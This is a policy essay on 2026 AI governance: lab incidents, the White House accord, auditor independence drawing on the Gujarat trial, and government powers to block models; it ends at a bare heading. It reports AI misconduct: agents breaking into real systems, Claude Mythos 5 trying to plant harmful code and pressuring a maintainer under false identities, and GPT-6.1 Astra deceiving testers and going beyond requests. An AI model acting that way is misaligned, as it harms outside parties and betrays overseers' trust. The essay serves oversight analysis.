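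Nobody has shown that any of this broke a written promise. OpenAI said it would review the incident with the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee under its safety framework. An internal auditor checking whether warnings reached the right people might have found the problem in May or June. At that time, one team had seen the agents misbehave, but the leaders who later handled the outage did not understand how much it mattered.

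The outside investigation could not determine why those warnings had no effect. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose those dates. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 records of agents at work and published a 91-page report on how the agents behaved. Public knowledge of the decisions people at OpenAI made in May and June comes largely from OpenAI's account and from what employees told reporters.

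After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can restart it. When staff receive the most serious kind of alert, they must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the staff on call had been free to let the test continue.

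In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got into real systems during tests. Anthropic had reported four such cases by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei called these incidents less severe than the Hugging Face attack, but wrote that every frontier company should act as if that attack had happened to it.

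### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Another failure that July happened during a test run by an outside overseer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

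The institute and Anthropic both published investigations in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that the institute replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it frequently said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

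This is weak evidence about Anthropic's promises, because the institute, not the company, was in charge of the test. It does show that an outside tester can make the same kind of mistake as a developer. Giving government evaluators more access to unprotected models will reduce some risks, but they will need to contain those models at least as carefully as the companies should.

### A model that OpenAI held back

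In September, by contrast, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests. It had also done more than people asked, without checking whether they wanted it to continue.

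OpenAI probably lost some sales by making this decision. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which customers will pay for. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more new models the week before, so it still had plenty to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and holding back one version for a month or two is much easier than giving up a whole line of models.

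The timing makes the decision hard to interpret. By then Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, other states had asked it to preserve documents, and the European Commission was questioning it. OpenAI might have cancelled the release anyway. But if the pressure contributed to the decision, the case supports outside scrutiny at least as much as it supports trusting developers.

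OpenAI also set the standard itself. If its executives had judged the same results good enough, the model would probably have gone on sale in October, and no American official would have had clear legal authority to stop it. Holding back its only competitive model for many months while nobody was watching would be a stronger test of a company's self-restraint. Anthropic also slowed down without a legal duty to do so when it decided in November to delay training its next model.

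### The White House accord

The day after news broke about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino sets out the four things they agreed a developer of frontier models should have:

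- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as use, and that keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems

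The first commitment responds directly to the summer's incidents, because it covers models in training and their access to other people's systems. The fourth could have helped with the ignored warnings at OpenAI, if employees' concerns had reached such a committee. Much of the rest is ordinary practice in banks and other large companies.

The accord creates no legal duties, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

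It also had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The first two columns of the table are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The third lists suggested evidence that a company had done more than the minimum.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that a company had kept it |
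|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team has a named leader, reports to the board, and covers models in testing as well as released ones |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor and publishes what it may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Outsiders can read the document and check its dates |
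| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The standards are in writing, and records show that staff apply them to internal tests |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Directors with no management role met, heard from the auditor, and recorded what the company must fix |

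A company could meet every deadline without becoming much safer. It could give an existing team a new title, sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, and adopt standards that it already met. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord's rules for auditors leave much unspecified. The last commitment is even weaker because each company only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee had not met by February could still say that it had tried.

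The record of the 2023 commitments suggests that the companies are most likely to keep the promises that outsiders can easily check. Most will probably announce a roadmap and name an auditor on time. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether staff apply the new standards to an unreleased model during a hurried test, which is where OpenAI's controls failed in July. The best evidence that a company applies its standards would be a case in which its internal team or auditor found a serious problem, the company stopped a test or a release because of it, and someone outside the company could confirm what happened.

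## Whether auditors chosen by the developer can be relied on

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the promise doesn't stop them from picking and paying their own. The Institute for Law & AI expects developers to pick and pay their own auditors under the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot too. The best evidence on whether auditors hired this way tell the truth comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial with Gujarat's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

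### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditing firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

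But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 plants stayed under the old rules and 233 came under new ones, which made four changes:

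- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

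Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56% were. About 29% of the readings were therefore false passes. Many of these were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For dust and soot, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

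Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement was not caused by better auditors.

The plants under the new rules then polluted less, by 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research centre. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced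 benefits worth $7,300.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also probably depend on one another. An auditor whose work was never rechecked could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and if auditors were not randomly assigned, a plant could reward a lenient one with next year's contract, whatever the rechecks found.

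Two years may also be too short to reveal new ways of cheating, such as collusion between the auditors and the engineers. 3ie (2019), which funds such studies, reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors across the state in January 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence them. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since then.

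### From chimneys to models

The same conflict of interest arises in AI, since an evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to please them. The trial shows that this can badly distort reports even when auditors need qualifications and can lose their licences.

The rechecks are much harder to copy for AI. The legal limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. AI risk has no such unit, so if one evaluator thinks a model is very unlikely to undermine human control and another thinks it moderately likely, their disagreement doesn't show that either was careless or dishonest. An agency also could not pay evaluators a bonus for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

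A second team could check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether the evaluator tested the same model that customers use, whether the company ran the tests it reported, and whether a skilled attacker can get past a filter within eight hours. A regulator could recheck a random sample of these findings. But evaluators might then take great care over the findings the regulator could recheck and much less over the overall judgement of risk, which matters more.

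Honest reports reduced pollution partly because the regulator punished the worst offenders, so an honest AI audit will change less if nobody acts on it.

The AI market is also smaller. Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms and hundreds of plants in the trial, whereas there are about five frontier developers. A small market might make evaluators more honest, because a bad report on a famous model could ruin the evaluator's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but they think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without a regulator. They also suggest that random assignments could last several years where auditors need a long time to learn how a client works. That would suit AI developers, which have complicated systems and valuable secrets.

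### Boeing's staff and Enron's accountants

American aviation shows the risk of an overseer relying on the company's own people. The FAA let some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, including on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues see the crashes as a warning about too much self-certification and deference, with commercial pressure overriding safety concerns. They add that overseers without their own technical expertise may become "rubber stamps" for the companies' decisions. A government that leaves AI testing to private evaluators will therefore still need engineers who can repeat some of the tests and recognise a poor report.

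Enron's collapse led Congress to regulate auditors, but companies still choose and pay them. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was sometimes checking work it had helped to design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such consulting and created a board that decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The board's inspectors have since repeatedly complained of carelessness and box-ticking. Policing auditors can remove some of their conflicts of interest, but they still want to keep their clients.

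### Little time and narrow questions

AI evaluators have less time, money and authority than financial auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but its law "describes a profession that does not exist", in the words of a column published by Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

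Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days. Most can send it questions and read its answers but cannot see how the company trained it. Some developers limit how many questions an evaluator may ask, or update the model during a test, which can make the earlier results useless. Companies often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, so a later model may do well because it has already seen the test. Several co-authors of this account work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo. They know these conditions at first hand, but their organisations would also gain from more demand for audits.

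The developer usually influences what an evaluator examines, when, and how much it may publish, through terms the two negotiate in confidential contracts. For example, OpenAI limited the dates covered by the Hugging Face investigation, which left out the earlier warnings. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot ask them what they found.

In Gujarat, the rules fixed what auditors had to measure, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant's owners had to lie. An AI evaluator may be able to please a developer without lying, by answering a narrow question truthfully and leaving readers with the impression that the whole company is safe. Random rechecks would not catch this, because the findings would be correct.

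An evaluator may also soften a criticism to get early access to the next model. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer can get a misleading verdict even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 16% chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer can consult all five in private and publish only the most favourable report, there is a 58% chance that at least one will pass the model. If an agency picks one evaluator at random and the developer has to publish the result, the chance falls to 16%.

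Anthropic acknowledges in its June framework that companies may look for the evaluator that asks least of them. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic deserves credit for proposing a limit on its own choice of evaluator, but the proposal is not law.

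Random assignment alone would leave evaluators financially dependent on very few clients. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is often considered a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, which is above both thresholds. Pooled funding, such as an industry-wide levy, would solve this problem if no developer could withhold its share. Insurers could also pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one because there is little evidence about which works best.

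Cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators would make it harder for an evaluator to impress a future employer with a favorable report, but they would also exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

Letting evaluators publish their findings would help with problems they notice but cannot fix. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise usually publish freely, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. METR has already seen an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

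| Fault | Proposed remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks a lenient evaluator | Random assignment | Yes, in Gujarat; only a proposal for AI |
| The evaluator needs the developer's money | Pooled funding | Yes, in Gujarat; donations already support some AI evaluators |
| Outsiders can't tell careful evaluators from careless ones | Ratings, backed by rechecks | Gujarat rechecks readings and an American board inspects financial audits; only a proposal for AI |
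| Evaluators hope for jobs at the developer | Cooling-off periods | Yes, in financial auditing; only a proposal for AI |
| The developer controls what the public learns | Freedom to publish | Partly, in METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic |
| The evaluator has too little time or access | Embedded evaluators | Yes, at Anthropic since October 2026 |

Random assignment, pooled funding and rechecks have the best evidence behind them, but that evidence covers only their combined use, and only for pollution. They also require a reasonable number of evaluators. If only two organisations can test a model for deception, choosing between them at random will achieve little. Governments that want to use these remedies may first have to pay for more evaluators. They would also need separate lists for different risks, so that a specialist in biological weapons is not assigned to test a company's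 defences against hackers.

### What professional auditors say about the accord

The White House accord uses none of these remedies. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out the day after the signing that the accord names no auditors. In November, two professional auditors complained that it sets no rules for auditors.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its safety controls, or leave its most serious risks out of the assessment, and still publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts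 and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and strict requirements could bring it customers and keep out cheaper rivals. But the worry about undercutting is reasonable, since Gujarat's plants were buying audits for less than an honest one cost. Gujarat also shows that some of the rules Desai wants would not be enough. Auditors there already had to meet minimum qualifications and follow a standard format, and they still passed more than half of the readings that were over the limit. Of the rules Desai lists, independent review of the auditors' work is closest to what the trial tested, but the trial combined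 it with random assignment of auditors and a fee that the plant did not control.

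## Whether a government can be trusted with the power to stop a model

A government agency doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it has less reason than a hired auditor to please them. It can still misuse the power to stop a model. Officials might punish a company they dislike, large developers might turn the power to their own advantage, or officials might know too little to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where in June 2026 the government forced a developer to withdraw two models although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose.

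### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The government and Anthropic were already in court by then. Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court's account of the dispute. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

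Any customer can stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The label went further, because it also barred other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued the government in two courts. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (JURIST, *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026). In August she ruled that labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label based on a different law. Two of its three judges accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign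 Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Developers therefore can't count on judges to protect them from retaliation when officials can cite national security.

### The order and the letter

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3 expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But section 5 preserves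 the powers that departments have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Amazon researchers found a way past some of those safeguards, and the government heard about it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

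The two sides disagreed about how serious the fault was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the bypass could give someone a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws. It later gave the same task to other models. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration attack that Fable had written. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it.

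On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Customers got Fable back the next day, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The government had never before asked an American AI company to do this before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied by first releasing the model to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The restriction lasted about two weeks. Afterwards, a White House official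 denied that OpenAI had needed approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, made that denial harder to believe at a House hearing in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). If a company that declines a review may get a letter like Anthropic's, the review is hardly voluntary.

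The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

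### A power to block without a law behind it

Two facts suggest that hostility to Anthropic affected the June decision. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very frightened of the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

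But officials also asked OpenAI for restraint that month, and they dropped the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. The promises they are known to have obtained from Anthropic concern security, not the company's views on weapons or surveillance. A real fear and a grudge could both have contributed to the controls, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered because Commerce never publicly explained the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce could have ended the speculation by describing the threat and saying whether other models posed it too.

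The legal basis was shaky too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had for years treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and companies had relied on three published opinions to that effect. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these abilities could plausibly help foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a ban this broad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call a chatbot's reply an export of the model. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

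Officials can also gain influence from such a power without using it again. Fortune (2026) observed that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's planned share sale and gave the company a reason to appease the administration. The James Madison Institute fears that a government able to delay a developer's revenue will first ask for safety measures and later for control over what models may output. Nobody has shown that American officials made such a demand as a condition of Fable's return, but if they did so privately, the company would have good reason to keep quiet.

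Officials stopped two models and held back a third without a permanent power to block models. Opponents of such a power can reasonably object to giving it to officials who behaved as they did in June with a borrowed one. But refusing to pass a law would leave officials with the same power, no published standard and no deadline for justifying its use. The events of June are therefore a better argument for defining the power in law than for doing without it. Anthropic took this view on the day its models were stopped, repeating that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

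That conclusion depends on courts enforcing the definition. Someone who expects judges to defer whenever officials mention national security might prefer to narrow export law without creating a new power, but then nobody could stop a model that really was dangerous.

### Who gains from strict rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A large company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. If the smaller company leaves the market because of the law, and would otherwise have taken $50 million a year in profit from the larger one, the larger company is $30 million a year better off.

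Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulation to hold back competitors, since it has asked for more regulation than most of its rivals. Amodei lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic supported. But the revenue thresholds in these laws place most of the duties on Anthropic and its main competitors. Anthropic's own federal framework would also exempt a start-up that earned $100 million and spent $300 million on research. The simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants to burden smaller companies, is therefore unlikely.

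The exemption for small developers may not last. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense. This has a good safety rationale, because a weapon designed with a small company's model is just as deadly. But if legislators also removed the revenue and spending tests, small developers would face the full cost of compliance, and the accusation of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

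The AI industry's political money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but such totals don't show whether a company was asking for stricter or weaker rules. In 2025 a group of investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to resist what they saw as excessive AI regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants more regulation. If strict rules clearly benefited the leading developers, the money would probably not be split this way.

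Companies may also want a law because they can plan around it. Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, compares AI with cryptocurrency. Even committed libertarians in that industry came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration used its powers against it unpredictably. After June, an AI developer could support licensing simply to avoid similarly unpredictable treatment.

Large developers have more to gain from influencing how strict the rules are for themselves. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws, and the bill that Anthropic circulated privately would have made a dangerous model harder to block than its public framework did. The companies are also offering to supply the tools for judging them. Anthropic has promised government testers technical staff, computing power and ready-made evaluations. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how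 serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. One of the scale's four criteria is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. That criterion is sensible, but the bypass that led to Fable's withdrawal would score low on it. A regulator with few engineers may have little choice but to adopt the companies' scale.

A company might also use the regulator against another company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the White House before the June letter. Kessler would not confirm this and told the hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it probably had little desire for the models to be withdrawn, but a direct competitor making a similar report would want that outcome.

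Customers have a reason to seek favours too. Two people familiar with the matter said in July that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If access lets one bank find flaws in its software months before another, both will lobby for it. A general rule about safeguards gives officials far fewer favours to grant.

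### What officials know and can find out

The June letter seems clumsy even if one agrees with its aim. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could cut researchers off from the model they needed to fix. Commerce exempted those employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic says the American government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Officials nevertheless stopped the model three days after it became available to millions of people, about the most disruptive time to do so.

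Kessler's bureau does not assess models. He told the House that this is the job of CAISI, which is part of the same department. Ball reports that senior officials hired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and fired him within days. The rest of CAISI's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies. CAISI had nevertheless tested Fable's old and new safeguards by the end of June and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government had people who could examine the model, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the decision to stop it.

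On 26 June Ball predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, because they did not know what would satisfy them. But Fable returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 became generally available about a week later, both before the administration had finished its framework. Officials could evidently decide without a standard, although outsiders cannot say what persuaded them.

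Money is part of the problem. The executive order provides no new funding and does not make clear which agency should do which technical work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The normal federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, while leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Ball adds that federal rules make it slow to buy computing power.

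Britain's experience suggests a government can do better if it tries. It launched the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million and has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, well above ordinary civil-service pay. Congress, by contrast, gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. But good staff also need access to models, and both institutes have depended on developers' consent to get it. The American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed testing before and after release, but they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. A legal right to test would secure access more quickly than any pay rise could.

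### Five protections and what they cost in time

Anthropic's framework places several limits on an agency that could block models. These limits address different worries, and some could leave a dangerous model in use for longer than others.

**Court orders.** If an agency has to sue before it can restrict a model, officials must give a judge their reasons. This mainly protects against abuse, though preparing for court should also expose some weak evidence before it does harm. Court orders take the most time, because people can keep using the model during the case. Judge Lin first ruled within four weeks of the Pentagon's label, which is quick for a court but slow if criminals are already using a model to attack hospitals.

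Letting the agency act only on the four violations in Anthropic's framework guards mainly against abuse. Under this limit, Commerce would have had to ask an evaluator to confirm Amazon's report in June, which might have taken a few days for a single bypass. The delay could be far longer for a danger not on the list, since Congress would have to add it. This limit also does little about capture if the developer chooses the evaluator.

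An equal-treatment rule would hold models with the same abilities to the same standard, whoever made them. This would address both favouritism and rivals' attempts to use the regulator against each other. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the rule would have required Commerce in June to restrict eight other models or explain why Fable was different. One of the eight, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, and an American order could not have withdrawn it worldwide. Testing several models takes longer than testing one, so a law could let the agency restrict the first model immediately, as long as it examines comparable ones within a few weeks.

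If a restriction stays in force until a court decides the appeal, the public stays protected, but the developer loses revenue if the restriction was a mistake. Appeals therefore need to be fast. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April the appeals court in Washington said it would work quickly on the Pentagon case because Anthropic was likely to suffer irreparable harm. The court ruled 170 days later, after the deadline for removing Claude had passed. An appeal that slow would outlast the few months in which a developer earns much of a frontier model's revenue, so the law would need to set the court a deadline rather than rely on a promise of speed.

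**Time limits.** In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model at once, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. This allows the fastest response of the five and still limits the damage from abuse or error. A 14-day limit would have ended the June restriction on 26 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to extend it. The restriction ended only four days later anyway, so the main benefit would have been that Commerce had to produce its evidence. A restriction could lapse before testers have finished with a dangerous model. Officials might also reissue the order each time it expired, unless the law required new evidence.

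Together, a time limit, fixed grounds and equal treatment would probably have prevented the worst features of the June episode while still allowing the government to act. But these protections would not give an agency better engineers, and they would bind officials only when those officials used the new law. Commerce could still send another export letter. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would make such a letter easier to defend in court by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. If Congress wants its limits to hold, it will have to require officials to use the new procedure whenever they want to stop a model's release, even when they believe national security is at stake.

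## Whether to delay a release for safeguards not yet shown to work

Most proposals to let officials block a model would have them act after an evaluator has found a serious danger. A developer often faces a harder decision earlier, when its tests have found nothing alarming but it could spend another month or two building a better filter or tightening its security. It cannot show in advance that the model needs the extra protection or that the protection will work. People who favour precautionary delay think the developer should sometimes wait anyway, because a safeguard that may do nothing can still be worth the delay.

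A developer considering a precautionary delay has no failed test to show its investors, and outsiders have none to cite against a company that decides not to wait. OpenAI, by contrast, had test results that fell short of its own standard when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why proof rarely comes first

Nobody can show that a safeguard against disaster works by running a trial like those for medicines, in which some patients get the drug and others don't. Suppose a filter lowers the chance of disaster from 1% per release to 0.7%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a statistician would need records of about 15,000 releases with the filter and 15,000 without it, including about 250 disasters in total.

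Developers therefore measure things that are easier to count, such as how many hired attackers get past a filter. The result covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Security against theft is even harder to judge, because a company that has never lost a model can't tell whether its defences worked or nobody skilled enough tried to steal one. The safeguard also may not exist yet when the developer has to decide whether to delay, so the developer would have to spend part of the delay building it before testing it.

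A developer usually has some evidence, for instance that a similar filter worked on an earlier model. It has to decide based on a rough estimate.

### A worked example

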